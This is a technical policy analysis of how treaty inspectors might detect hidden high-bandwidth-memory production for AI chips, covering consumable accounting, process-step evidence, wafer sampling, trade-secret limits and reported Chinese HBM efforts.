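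An inspector could estimate from copper purchases how many wafers a plating machine handled, but could hardly tell whether they had vias, because most of the copper never enters one. Suppose each die has 20,000 vias, 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, and a wafer has 430 dies. The vias hold less than 0.08 grams of copper. If plating also leaves a surplus layer 2 µm thick on the wafer's surface, that layer weighs nearly 1.3 grams, about 17 times as much. According to An and Zhao, HBM makers also plate the microbumps. The organic additives that make copper fill a hole from the bottom up are more specific evidence, though interposer makers need them too.

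Slurry has the same weakness because consumption per wafer depends heavily on the recipe. An HBM maker polishes after filling the vias, after depositing insulating films and after forming copper pads, and An and Zhao say that packaging needs thicker films and longer polishing than ordinary chipmaking.

Temporary adhesive is the best evidence among the consumables, because hardly anyone buys it in quantity except to hold wafers or packages on carriers, and each bonded wafer needs a fresh coat. A layer 50 µm thick on a 300 mm carrier contains 3.5 ml, but spin coating throws off much of what the machine dispenses, so 10 to 20 ml per wafer is a reasonable guess. A line that used EV Group's inorganic release layer might not buy any, because that layer replaces the organic adhesive.

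Dicing blades are the worst evidence of HBM production among the consumables. A 300 mm wafer needs about 12 metres of cutting for dies of HBM4's size and about 110 metres for 1.6 mm² motion sensors, so a sensor maker would wear out far more blades per wafer. A factory that cuts with a laser needs none. Tape is easier to interpret because a wafer takes one sheet each time it is mounted. Nearly every wafer sits on tape when a saw cuts it, so the number of sheets roughly matches the number of wafers the site cut, whatever chips they held.

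### DISCO's sales of wheels and blades

DISCO reports sales of its wheels and blades, which it calls precision processing tools, separately from sales of its machines. It counts the tools as sold when they ship. Its management says these shipments follow how heavily customers use their machines.

Consumables were 22% of DISCO's shipments in October to December 2025, or about ¥25 billion, up 8% on the previous quarter and 9% on the year, according to the company. They rose to a new record in April to June 2026, which DISCO (2026) attributes to both high utilisation and exchange rates. A dollar was worth 160.4 yen that quarter, up from 144.1 a year earlier, so a customer who spent the same number of dollars on wheels would have spent 11% more in yen, even if it ground no more wafers.

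Consumables sales can rise while machine sales fall, because they depend on how much the installed machines are used. In July to September 2025, DISCO's grinder shipments dropped 20% from the previous quarter and its dicing saw shipments 29%, yet consumables reached a record, according to FilingReader (2025), a service that summarises company filings automatically. Customers had paused buying machines but kept running the ones they had. An analyst who tracked only machine sales would have wrongly concluded that use was falling that quarter.

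A verifier still can't locate a memory line from these totals, because DISCO doesn't divide consumables by application. Wheels for HBM, flash memory and power chips are all in one figure. The totals are also too large for one line's purchases to stand out. If wheels and blades cost $5 per wafer (an assumed price), a hidden line of 10,000 wafers a month would spend $150,000 a quarter, or about ¥24 million. That is 0.1% of DISCO's consumable shipments, and the range of values that round to their 22% share is nearly fifty times as wide. A verifier would need the orders of individual customers.

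### Balancing the books for one site

With those orders, an inspector could compare what a site used with what its declared output should have needed:

use = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

unexplained use = use − (expected use per wafer × declared wafers)

The IAEA does similar accounting for uranium and plutonium and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for".

A hypothetical interposer plant declares 20,000 wafers a month and bonds each one to a carrier once. All quantities in this example are assumed. At 20 ml of adhesive per wafer, a year's 240,000 wafers should need 4,800 litres. The plant began the year with 400 litres, bought 5,300 and ended with 500, so it used 5,200. The unexplained 400 litres would be enough for 20,000 more wafers, or about 1,700 a month. If those were HBM wafers, they would supply enough memory for about 4,500 accelerators a month.

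But the discrepancy would also disappear if the true rate were 21.7 ml per wafer. Factories lose adhesive when they flush the pipes, run test wafers, redo bad coatings and discard expired bottles. An inspector who knows the rate only to within 10% can't conclude anything from an 8% gap.

The effect of such errors on what an inspector can detect is straightforward to calculate. Suppose the error in the rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, expressed as a share of the rate. The inspector sets the alarm so that an honest plant sets it off 5% of the time, and wants to catch a cheating plant 95% of the time. Let W be the declared wafers and H the smallest hidden output that meets this standard. Then

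H ÷ W = 2a ÷ (1 − a), where a = 1.645 × s

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the mean beyond which 5% of a bell curve lies on one side. The formula assumes that the inspector knows the stocks, purchases and declared wafers exactly, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

| Error in the rate (s) | Smallest hidden output caught, as a share of declared output | At 20,000 declared wafers a month | At 5,000 declared wafers a month |
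|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 7,900 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 18% | 3,600 | 900 |
| 1% | 3.3% | 670 | 170 |

At the larger plant, an error of 10% could hide enough HBM for about 21,000 accelerators a month. If the errors for different consumables were independent, balancing four at once, each with a rate uncertain by 10%, would be about as good as balancing one with a rate uncertain by 5%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a factory that redoes many wafers uses more of everything.

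The operator can also deliberately misstate the rate. If the plant declared 20 ml per wafer but used 15, its 4,800 litres would cover 320,000 wafers, and its records would balance even with 80,000 of those wafers left out. Inspectors would have to measure the rate themselves, for instance by reading the volume set in the coating machine's recipe and weighing a bottle before and after a batch. They would also need to return without notice, since the operator could change the recipe afterwards.

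Carriers are easy to count but harder to use in a balance, because the number of times each one is reused can vary. Thomas Rapps of SUSS told Semiconductor Engineering that process chemicals can etch and degrade a carrier over time, so some may not reach the usual limit of ten uses. An order of 24,000 carriers would cover 240,000 wafers at ten uses each but only 120,000 at five. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a serial number on every carrier and a log of each pass through the bonder.

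The balance gives the strongest evidence when the declared use is zero. A camera-sensor factory that bonds its wafers permanently should need almost no temporary adhesive. If it bought 240 litres a year, enough for 1,000 wafers a month at the assumed rate, the inspector could tell that something was missing from the declaration even if that rate were inaccurate. An error in the rate would affect only the estimate of how many wafers were involved. An engineering trial could explain a few litres, but steady monthly orders would be hard to explain that way.

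### The American 1% rule for finished stacks

The American check on stacks sent out for packaging, with its 1% tolerance, is a balance of this kind for HBM itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets certain exporters send stacks without a licence to a site that packages them with processors, if the processor's designer bought the stacks directly. The exception covers only stacks with a bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so it is limited to memory much older than HBM4, which reaches about 14. The contents list in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* still included the section in August 2026.

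The exporter's checks depend on who owns the packaging site. American packagers, and those from listed friendly countries, confirm in writing that they packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other packager must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. If the quantities sent and returned differ by more than 1%, the exporter can't pass the finished chips to the designer, or send more HBM to the designer or the packager, until it resolves the gap. If it can't, its report to the Bureau must give both quantities, the packager's address and the steps taken so far.

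For 10,000 stacks, the rule allows 100 to be missing. Reliably detecting a 1% gap with an adhesive balance would require a consumption rate accurate to about 0.3%, which is 0.06 ml in every 20 ml, or roughly one drop. No factory is likely to know its losses that well. Stacks are much easier to account for because they are expensive, whole units that don't evaporate or go down a drain.

Even so, 1% may be too tight for stacks. The rule, read literally, counts only the stacks inside finished chips. If the packager scrapped 2% of the chips because they failed after the memory was attached, 2% of the stacks would be missing for an innocent reason. The exporter could check this by asking for the scrap. An inspector who finds an adhesive discrepancy can't make a similar check, because the used adhesive has already been dissolved in solvent and mixed with other users' adhesive.

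The rule's tolerance is therefore a poor model for consumables. A treaty would do better to set a separate tolerance for each material, based on measured variation at several honest plants, and to treat a discrepancy as a reason to count wafers.

### Copper on a used wheel

A used consumable can also carry traces of what it touched. Rick Reed of Amkor warned that copper sticks to the wheel if a grinder cuts into buried vias. Inspectors could collect used wheels and have a laboratory test them for copper.

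The amounts would be easy to detect. With the vias assumed above, grinding 1 µm too deep across a whole wafer would remove about 1.5 milligrams of copper. If 1% of that stayed on the wheel, the residue would contain 15 micrograms. A laboratory can detect far less by dissolving the residue in acid and analysing it with a mass spectrometer.

A competent HBM maker avoids this accident by stopping the grinder just above the vias. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of used wheels from lines with vias have picked up copper from a wafer, against 0.5% of wheels from other lines. A contaminated wheel would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of a line with vias. A clean wheel would have a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence against one. Any realistic figures would give the same asymmetry.

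Copper on a wheel can also come from sources other than AI-memory production. Some wheels have copper powder in the material that binds the diamonds, so the laboratory would need an unused wheel of the same model for comparison. Fan-out packagers sometimes grind moulded wafers until copper posts appear, which coats the wheel in copper on every wafer. Those wheels should also carry traces of the moulding compound, which grinding bare DRAM wafers would not leave.

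Used slurry and polishing pads are more reliable in one respect, because the last polish of the back of an HBM wafer deliberately exposes the copper, and every wafer leaves some behind. But polishers that work on the front of ordinary chips also pick up copper from the wiring, so copper in the factory's drain would not be unusual. The inspector would have to sample a particular machine whose declared job involves no copper, such as one that smooths the backs of flash memory wafers.

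A copper stain on a grinding wheel would show that the grinder came into contact with copper at some point in the wheel's life, but not when, or whether the wafer was memory, an interposer or stacked logic. Plutonium traces can be dated, because plutonium slowly turns into americium, which chemical separation removes. The amount of americium therefore shows how long ago the separation took place. This let inspectors check North Korea's account. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but samples from the site suggested that it had done so several times over about three years.

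It is unclear whether any laboratory has tested used wheels or slurry as a way to inspect a factory. A trial would be cheap. A research line that makes vias and grinds wafers, such as the one at Tohoku University, could supply wheels that had ground wafers with and without vias, and a laboratory could try to tell them apart in a blind test. The trial should include wheels that had never touched a via but had shared a room, cooling water or operators with wheels that had.

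### How a producer could defeat the count

A state could stockpile before inspections begin. At an assumed 1,000 wafers per wheel, a line of 10,000 wafers a month needs ten coarse and ten fine wheels a month, so a five-year supply is 1,200 wheels, which would fit in a storeroom. Gases and carriers also keep for years. Adhesive is harder to stockpile, because the line would need 200 litres a month and most adhesives expire within a year. Expiry dates are cautious, and a maker could test old adhesive and keep using it, though probably not for five years. The balance is only reliable if the state declares its opening stock truthfully, so inspectors would want to see the storerooms on their first visit.

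Waste is harder to prepare in advance. Grinding a 300 mm wafer from 775 µm to 35 µm removes about 120 grams of silicon, so a factory that thins 10,000 wafers a month puts about 1.2 tonnes into its cooling water each month. The mass removed from each wafer can be calculated from its starting and final thickness, so it is far more predictable than wheel wear. The factory must filter out the silicon and get rid of it. An inspectorate could weigh the dried sludge, allowing for debris from saws and polishers. It could not tell from the weight how many of the wafers were HBM, because a flash wafer leaves about as much silicon as an HBM wafer.

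Substitute suppliers are a more lasting problem than stockpiles. Chinese companies already sell slurry, plating additives and temporary adhesives, and they would have no duty to report to a treaty body unless their government agreed. A state could also switch to an inorganic release layer, so that adhesive no longer appears in its purchase records, or to laser separation, which could replace much of the grinding.

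Consumables are least useful as evidence where the declared product is an interposer. An HBM wafer uses the same gases, adhesive, carriers and wheels as an interposer wafer, in similar amounts, so an operator could make HBM instead of interposers and the consumption records would still match the declaration. The inspector would then have to count the interposers that leave the plant. If 20,000 wafers a month went onto carriers and only 15,000 wafers' worth of interposers came out, the operator would have to show the inspector 5,000 scrapped wafers or explain where the missing wafers went.

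## What the whole process sequence shows at one site

Finding the whole process sequence at one site rules out many innocent explanations, because most owners of deep etchers, grinders and debonders, apart from interposer makers, need only some of the steps in an HBM line. But a factory that works with buried copper vias needs almost all of the machines together, so finding five of them is much less than five times as informative as finding one.

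### Which products need which steps

The table compares nine steps across seven products. The server DRAM goes into the largest server memory modules, which contain stacked DRAM dies connected by vias. The dimensions are a mix of published figures and rough values that engineers commonly quote.

| Step | HBM | Via-stacked server DRAM | Silicon interposer | Stacked image sensor | MEMS | Power device | 3D NAND flash |
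|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep silicon etch | Vias about 5 µm wide, 30–50 µm deep | Vias a few dozen µm deep | Vias about 10 µm wide, 100 µm deep | Sometimes vias, a few µm deep | Trenches 20–50 µm deep, rarely vias | Some trenches 40–50 µm deep | No |
| Via liner | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it has vias | Rarely | No | No |
| Copper fill | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it has vias | Rarely | No | No |
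| Temporary bond | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Thinning | To 25–50 µm | To a few dozen µm | To about 100 µm | To 3–6 µm | Varies widely | To 20–120 µm | To 25–50 µm |
| Reveal etch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| Back-side contacts | Copper pads 20–40 µm apart | Copper pads | Wiring and solder bumps | Sometimes | Sometimes | One sheet of metal | No |
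| Debond | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Stacking | 8–16 core dies on a base die | 4 or 8 dies | Processor and HBM side by side on top | 2 or 3 wafers, bonded permanently | Sometimes a second wafer | No | 8 or 16 dies, joined by wires |

Only HBM, via-stacked server DRAM and interposers normally need the full sequence. Stacked logic, which the table leaves out, needs most of it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Transformation Of 2D-ICs Into 3D-ICs Using Shuttle Chips From Multi-Project Wafers*, which includes the abstract of a Tohoku University paper, lists stacked processor cache, HBM and image sensors as current uses of vias.

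The deep holes in 3D NAND flash memory run through layers of film deposited on top of the wafer, so cutting them takes a different kind of etcher from the one used for through-silicon vias. Samsung (2014) also distinguishes flash, whose tall structures sit inside a single die, from vias, which connect separate dies.

Some of the table's empty cells may fill up, so an inspectorate that relied on it would have to revise it every few years. SK Hynix is working on a product that stacks flash dies with vias like those in HBM, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Baby Steps Toward 3D DRAM* describes growing demand for vias in radio, power and MEMS devices.

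### Why five machines are not five pieces of evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the observations are independent, both among sites that make undeclared HBM and among sites that don't. The general rule for two observations, A and B, is

ratio for A and B together = [P(A given H) ÷ P(A given not H)] × [P(B given H and A) ÷ P(B given not H and A)]

where H again means that the site makes undeclared HBM. The second bracket is the ratio that B has among sites where the inspector has already seen A. If nearly every innocent site with A also has B, that ratio is close to 1, however rare B is elsewhere.

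In the earlier example of 600 legitimate owners and two hidden HBM sites, suppose both hidden sites own all five machines in the table below. Suppose also that 400 of the legitimate owners have a grinder, 300 a deep etcher, 120 a debonder, 60 a machine for plating copper into vias and 30 a reveal etcher. The likelihood ratios for the individual machines are then 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 20, which multiply to 3,000.

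The 30 owners of reveal etchers are interposer plants, stacked-logic plants, server DRAM plants and research lines, and they also own the other four machines. The overlaps in the table's second column are also assumed.

| Machines found so far | Innocent sites that have them all | Innocent sites if ownership were independent | True chance of undeclared HBM | Chance by naive multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
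| Grinder | 400 | 400 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Also a deep etcher | 100 | 200 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Also a debonder | 50 | 40 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Also a via-plating machine | 35 | 4 | 5.4% | 33% |
| Also a reveal etcher | 30 | 0.2 | 6.3% | 91% |

Multiplying the separate ratios as if they were independent makes the inspector about 91% sure, when the true chance is one in sixteen. This overstates the odds 150 times, because it predicts that almost no innocent site would own all five machines, but 30 do. In the second row, multiplying slightly understates the evidence from finding both an etcher and a grinder, because many sensor makers in the example own an etcher but no grinder.

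The full sequence is much stronger evidence than a grinder, a deep etcher or a debonder by itself. In this calculation it is no stronger than the reveal etcher alone, since both leave 30 sites that don't make AI memory and a 6.3% chance that a given site makes it. In practice, some packaging houses probably own a reveal etcher but no via etcher, so the other machines would add a little evidence. They also help when an inspector isn't sure whether a plasma etcher is a reveal machine or an ordinary thinning machine, because a via-plating machine next door makes a reveal machine more likely.

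A site has all five machines because it handles thin silicon with copper vias. An inspector should therefore count them as one piece of evidence, then look for evidence that distinguishes between products with such vias. Suppose five of the 30 innocent sites receive DRAM wafers, and only one of those five handles dies with thousands of vias each. Learning that a site receives DRAM wafers would raise the chance from 6.3% to 29%, and finding thousands of vias per die would then raise it to 67%. Those two facts would raise the chance far more than the last four machines in the table do.

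### Server memory stacked with vias

The product closest to HBM dates from 2014, when Samsung announced 64 GB server modules with 36 chips each. Every chip was a stack of four DRAM dies. Samsung ground the dies to "a few dozen micrometers" and started up a manufacturing system dedicated to this kind of packaging.

Samsung's announcement describes thinning the dies and then making the vias. Yole Group's *The First Memory product with Via-Middle TSV*, a notice about a teardown of the module, reports that Samsung made the vias before thinning, as in HBM. The teardown is probably more accurate, since Samsung was writing for general readers. It also showed that Samsung had used temporary adhesive and filled the vias with copper from the bottom up.

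Later modules resemble HBM more closely. *Industry's First 7.2 Gbps 512GB DDR5 Module*, a Samsung conference poster by Park, Kim and colleagues, describes a stack of eight dies in a package 1.0 mm high, where the previous generation had four dies in 1.2 mm. The team cut the gap between dies by about 40% and lists thin-wafer handling among the techniques it needed. In May, Micron (2026) began sending customers samples of a 256 GB module with via-stacked dies, which it advertises for AI servers. A via line in a DRAM factory can therefore serve AI customers without making any HBM.

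Legitimate production that uses vias may grow. Samsung and SK Hynix are putting their flexible DRAM capacity into server memory and other ordinary products while keeping their promised HBM volumes, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*. Only the largest server modules need vias, so it isn't clear how much this will increase the use of via lines.

The number of vias best distinguishes HBM from via-stacked server memory. Each HBM2 core die has more than 5,000 vias, over 36 times as many as a via-stacked server die of the same capacity (Samsung, 2016), which implies roughly 140 for the server die. A later stack of 12 dies has more than 60,000 vias, or about 5,000 per die (Samsung, 2019). HBM4's count of more than 20,000 widens the gap. Even if newer server dies had several times as many vias, they would still have far fewer than HBM.

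The stacks also differ at the bottom. In via-stacked server memory, one of the DRAM dies is the master and has the only connection to the outside, according to Synopsys' *Samsung DDR4-3DS*. An HBM stack sits on a separate base die. If a site that claimed to stack server memory received wafers of base dies, that would cast doubt on the claim.

HBM and stacked server memory take about the same time on etchers, grinders and bonders, so machine time can't be used to tell them apart. An etcher cuts every hole on a wafer at once, so a wafer with 140 vias per die takes about as long as one with 20,000. The adhesive, carriers and grinding are also about the same. If a plant declared 10,000 wafers a month of stacked server memory and secretly gave half of its capacity to HBM, it would need a different DRAM design, base dies and more precise stacking, but its hours on those tools would be about the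 same. At the yields assumed earlier, the diverted half would supply enough HBM for about 13,000 accelerators a month.

A DRAM design that is ready for vias does little to show that a site is making them. Gibb, writing on the industry site SemiWiki, examined a Samsung server module in which each package held a single die. The dies had small extra pads beside their normal contacts, apparently so that Samsung could later stack the same design using vias. An inspector who recognised those pads would still need to find copper running through the silicon.

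### Interposer lines

An interposer plant can own every machine on the list and have HBM on site without making any, because many such plants also mount processors and memory on the interposers and receive finished stacks from memory makers. The American 1% rule for packagers is meant to detect missing stacks, but an inspector at a suspected HBM site should look for extra ones. If 100,000 stacks arrived in a year and 130,000 left inside finished packages, the plant made the other 30,000 or received them without recording them.

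The incoming wafers differ too. An interposer starts as a blank wafer, so few interposer makers would have a reason to receive DRAM wafers.

However, an interposer plant would be well suited to finishing DRAM wafers that already have vias, because its bonders, grinders, reveal etchers and plating machines could do the work after some changes. It would have to grind to 30–50 µm, the thickness TrendForce gives for HBM dies, and it would need machines that stack thin dies. The plant might already own machines that place dies on interposers, but stacking sixteen thin dies is harder.

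A treaty that limits AI accelerators would probably require interposer plants to declare themselves anyway, since most accelerators need an interposer. The inspectorate would then have to watch for HBM work inside those plants, which would require access to them as well as their addresses.

### Tohoku University's research line

The via line at Tohoku University would meet almost every item on any checklist. Besides the etcher, bonder, grinder and plating machine described earlier, GINTI, the centre that runs the line, lists a lithography machine with infrared alignment, which can line up a pattern on one side of a wafer with marks on the other. A factory that puts contacts on the back of a wafer needs some way to do this. GINTI's *One-Stop Solution from Concept, Design, Fabrication & Testing* also lists microbumps, stacking of chips and wafers, and small-volume production as services.

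The university also has a long record with stacked memory. Slides from the chip-design conference ASP-DAC list a three-layer memory chip Tohoku presented in 2000 and a ten-layer one in 2005. An inspector who judged only by machines and past work would have to rank Tohoku among the most suspicious sites in the world.

Tohoku University's line differs from HBM production in scale. It occupies a cleanroom of 1,500 square metres, according to GINTI's *R&D FAB*. Semiconportal's *GINTI launches fully fledged 3D stacking LSI fabrication service*, published in 2014, the year the full service opened, gives its capacity as about 1,000 wafers of 300 mm a year. In *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), TrendForce expected the memory industry to have via capacity for about 250,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. Tohoku's line would have needed about 3,000 years to process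 as many wafers as the industry could process in one year at that capacity.

Not every research line is small enough to dismiss on size alone, though. If all 1,000 wafers had been HBM with factory yields, they would have supplied about 2,700 accelerators a year. The centre hoped to reach 3,000 wafers a year and eventually 10,000. On the same generous assumptions, 10,000 wafers would supply about 27,000 accelerators. A line of that size might matter under a treaty with a low threshold, although a research line's yields would be much worse and the line has no way to make the DRAM wafers itself.

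Research lines also work differently from HBM makers. Semiconportal reports almost 40 prototype orders from customers in Japan and abroad, so the records should show many designs in small batches, whereas an HBM maker runs one or two designs through the same steps thousands of times. The line remains in use, and Tohoku University lists the centre in a stacked-chip project that runs until March 2028.

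Other research sites would cause the same false alarm. SEMATECH, an American chip-industry research consortium, completed a 300 mm pilot line in Albany, New York, with every process for via-middle stacking, according to the trade site 3D InCites. Even DRAM wafers can be there for research. For example, the Takayuki Ohba Laboratory in Tokyo has thinned 300 mm DRAM wafers to 3 µm.

A research line might matter more for the people it trains than for the wafers it makes. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributes Micron's small HBM capacity at the time, which TrendForce put at 20,000 wafers a month, to a lack of experience with through-silicon vias. Micron had not used them for HBM in the generations up to HBM2. If a company with Micron's resources had this trouble, a hidden programme would probably want its engineers to practise somewhere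 first. An inspectorate could reasonably ask a research line's operators who their customers are.

### What an inspector inside the factory could check

A large company might own an etcher, grinders and debonders because it makes motion sensors, flash memory and fan-out packages at the same site, even though no wafer goes through all three types of machine. An inspector on site could follow the wafers to see whether any do.

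Chip factories keep a computer log of every machine each batch of wafers goes through and when. The log of a DRAM batch that becomes HBM would show the extra via steps and, later, the carrier work. TweakTown, a hardware news site, reports, citing TrendForce, that HBM's production cycle is one and a half to two months longer than that of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM. A cheating operator could edit the logs but would have to make them match the records in each machine.

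Recipes and measurement files from different steps can be compared because the dimensions at one step constrain the next. If the etcher's records show vias 55 µm deep, the reveal etch has to expose them at slightly less than that depth, and the finished silicon should be about 50 µm thick. A plant that declares 100 µm interposers but records 55 µm vias is making a different product or a second one.

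The depth records may also contain pictures. The sensor that Alliata and colleagues tested shares its optical path with a microscope camera, which photographs the vias to measure their width. On one wafer type, some areas had vias 15 µm apart in one direction and 30 µm in the other, while other areas had clusters of nine vias 10 µm apart. An inspector could use such images to estimate how many vias a die has without handling a wafer. Factories often measure only a sample of wafers, so the number of files gives a minimum for production.

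Throughput shows how much the sequence could have produced. No more wafers can finish than the slowest step allows:

largest possible output = the smallest capacity among the required steps

With the machine speeds assumed earlier, a site with four etch chambers, ten grinders, one bonder and one debonder could etch 12,000 wafers a month, grind 60,000, bond 5,000 and debond about 10,000. At most 5,000 wafers a month could go through the whole sequence, and most of the grinding must be for another product. If every step had capacity for about 10,000 wafers, the machines would look more like one planned line. An interposer line would have similarly matched capacities, so comparing them distinguishes a real line from unrelated machines but doesn't identify what the line makes.

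Incoming wafers are easier to identify. An inspector can tell a DRAM wafer from a blank one by eye, because the finished circuits form a visible grid. To tell an HBM wafer from an ordinary DRAM wafer, the inspector needs infrared light to see the vias. Alliata and colleagues used infrared to measure the bottoms of unfilled vias through the silicon, from the back of the wafer. Copper-filled vias should also show up, because copper reflects infrared, and an inspector could count them on a full-thickness wafer without damaging it.

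Die samples come closest to showing whether a site makes AI memory, because a laboratory can see the DRAM arrays, count the vias and measure the contacts. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, a teardown of Micron's HBM3E, also covers the bonding materials, the filler between dies and how Micron cut them. Several features together are better evidence than any one. For example, Semiconductor Digest reports 24,070 vias and an estimated thickness of 25 to 50 µm for an AMD processor die, both similar to HBM, but the die's circuits would still identify it as a processor.

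The number of samples depends on how much of the output the operator is hiding. If a share f of the wafers on a line are HBM and the inspector picks n wafers at random, the chance that at least one is HBM is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one HBM wafer, the inspector needs to sample 29 wafers if one in ten is HBM, 59 if one in twenty is, and 299 if one in a hundred is. These figures assume a random choice. An operator who was warned could move the HBM wafers out of the building or stop processing them for a week, so the inspector would have to arrive unannounced and choose from the wafers waiting at the machines rather than from a rack the operator had prepared.

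### What those checks would expose

Memory makers guard the information an inspector wants. According to ServeTheHome, SK Hynix names via formation, microbumps, thinning and stacking as the main difficulties in HBM packaging, so its recipes for those steps are among its most valuable. A country barred from buying HBM equipment would also learn a good deal from those recipes. An inspectorate with staff from many countries could leak knowledge that export controls are meant to withhold.

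Batch logs would reveal yields, because they record which wafers the factory scrapped. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, estimate that only about half of the dies Samsung made last year on its newest DRAM process worked. Samsung's customers and rivals would like to confirm that figure.

The table suggests narrower versions of each check. None has had a trial in a memory factory, as far as published work shows.

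| Evidence | Secret at risk | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes | How to run each step | Target depth, final thickness and carrier type only |
| Etch-depth records | Via layout, process control | Depths and dates, without images |
| Batch logs | Yields, production times | The list of steps, without scrap data |
| Machine counters | How busy the factory is | Whether the total exceeds the declared output |
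| Infrared view of a wafer | Part of the circuit layout | Whether a die has more than 1,000 vias |
| Die sample | The whole design | Analysis on site, with the pieces returned |

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by letting a state under challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer displays and limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present. The via count suits this approach because the gap between about 140 and 5,000 vias is so wide that a yes-or-no answer loses almost nothing. The approach works poorly for recipes, because an inspector who sees only two or three numbers can't tell whether they belong to the recipe the factory really uses.

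Scher and Thiergart argue, mainly about data centres, that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for claims about chip production. An operator who loads DRAM wafers into a via etcher every night knows what the products are, and an interview limited to that question would expose few trade secrets. In a state that punishes informants, though, an interview with a manager in the room would provide little evidence.

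### When two factories share the sequence

A state could avoid having the whole sequence at one site by splitting it between two factories. The easiest point to split it is after the front of the DRAM wafer is complete, with its vias buried and its microbumps in place, because the wafer is still thick enough to travel in an ordinary wafer box. The second factory would do the back-side steps and the stacking.

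Splitting the sequence between factories at an earlier step is much harder. Sending unfinished DRAM wafers to another factory for vias and back would risk contaminating them twice. A packaging house might instead make vias from the back of finished dies, a technique that Tohoku's line offers for prototypes. The DRAM factory would then need no via etcher, but it would still have to make dies with HBM's wide interface and leave room for the vias. Making vias one die at a time would also be slow.

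Legitimate HBM makers already divide some of the work. Hsu (2025), in slides for a memory conference, lists TSMC, Samsung's logic business and Micron's Hiroshima factory as sources of HBM4 base dies. Ahmad and colleagues report that SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, and that Samsung used the same DRAM process for core and base dies until HBM4. A hidden HBM4 line that followed SK Hynix's example would need base dies from an advanced logic factory, giving an inspector another shipment to notice. A state could avoid this by making an older generation of HBM.

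If the sequence were divided between two sites, each would lack some of the steps. A packaging house with a reveal etcher but no via etcher must be receiving wafers that already have vias, and a DRAM factory that etches vias but has no carrier equipment must be sending its wafers elsewhere. Neither site looks like an HBM line by itself, but an inspector could ask the packaging house who supplies its wafers and the DRAM factory where it sends them.

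A line making 10,000 wafers a month would transfer about 13 boxes of 25 wafers a day, which fit in one van. Ordinary DRAM also leaves its factory as whole wafers bound for a packaging house, so neither a satellite image of the van nor the shipping papers would look odd. But an inspector who opened a box could check the wafers for buried vias under infrared light. A full-thickness DRAM wafer with thousands of them per die has hardly any use except HBM.

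An inspector could also compare records from the DRAM factory and the declared packaging house. If the factory's etchers processed 10,000 wafers in a month and the packaging house received 6,000, the other 4,000 went into storage, into scrap or to a third site. The inspector would need access to both sites and trustworthy counters on the etchers.

The limit on throughput also applies to a whole country. An inspectorate could add up the capacity of all known sites at each step, such as via etching or carrier bonding, and take the smallest total as the most HBM the country could make. That ceiling would be too low if some of the work happened abroad. A DRAM maker could send wafers to a packaging house in a country outside the treaty and import finished stacks. The treaty body would then depend on customs officers to recognise the wafers leaving or the stacks returning.

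## What outsiders have been able to see of China's HBM programmes

China's HBM effort is a rough substitute for testing these checks on a hidden memory line. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced HBM and some of the machines that make it, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can't openly sell their main AI memory there. Chinese designers of AI chips badly want a domestic supply. Reporters, stock analysts and competitors have spent almost three years trying to find out who is building one. They have found three efforts, at the memory maker CXMT, the foundry XMC and the electronics company Huawei.

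Most of what outsiders know about China's HBM programmes comes from anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware's November 2026 review, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, takes its information on fab counts, products and finances from filings and company statements, but warns that its account of HBM progress rests largely on reports citing anonymous sources.

### CXMT's first tool orders

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, is China's largest DRAM maker. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly aims to make HBM memory for AI chips*, Nikkei reported in early 2024 that CXMT had ordered and received equipment for assembling and testing HBM from American and Japanese suppliers. Two of Nikkei's sources said the US government had licensed Applied Materials and Lam Research to sell CXMT chip-making tools in mid-2023.

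Tool purchases were therefore among the first public signs of the programme, about two and a half years before any report that CXMT was making modern HBM. But the Nikkei article doesn't name a via etcher, a grinder or a temporary bonder. The orders were evidence of HBM work because Nikkei's sources knew what they were for. Applied Materials and Lam also sell machines for ordinary DRAM, and CXMT was raising money for a second DRAM factory at the time, so a list of models alone could easily have been explained as equipment for ordinary DRAM.

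In a May 2024 Reuters story carried by TimesLIVE, *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*, three people said CXMT had developed sample HBM chips with Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company. Two sources said CXMT and other Chinese firms were meeting regularly with Korean and Japanese equipment makers to buy HBM tools. An inspectorate with access to those makers' sales records might have learned of this interest before anyone signed an order.

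Patents provided an even earlier sign. Reuters counted almost 130 CXMT patents on making and using HBM, with 14 published in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 69 in the first months of 2024. Patents are public and dated, and the company's name is on them, but they don't show whether a production line exists or where it is. A state hiding a programme from a treaty body could also avoid filing any.

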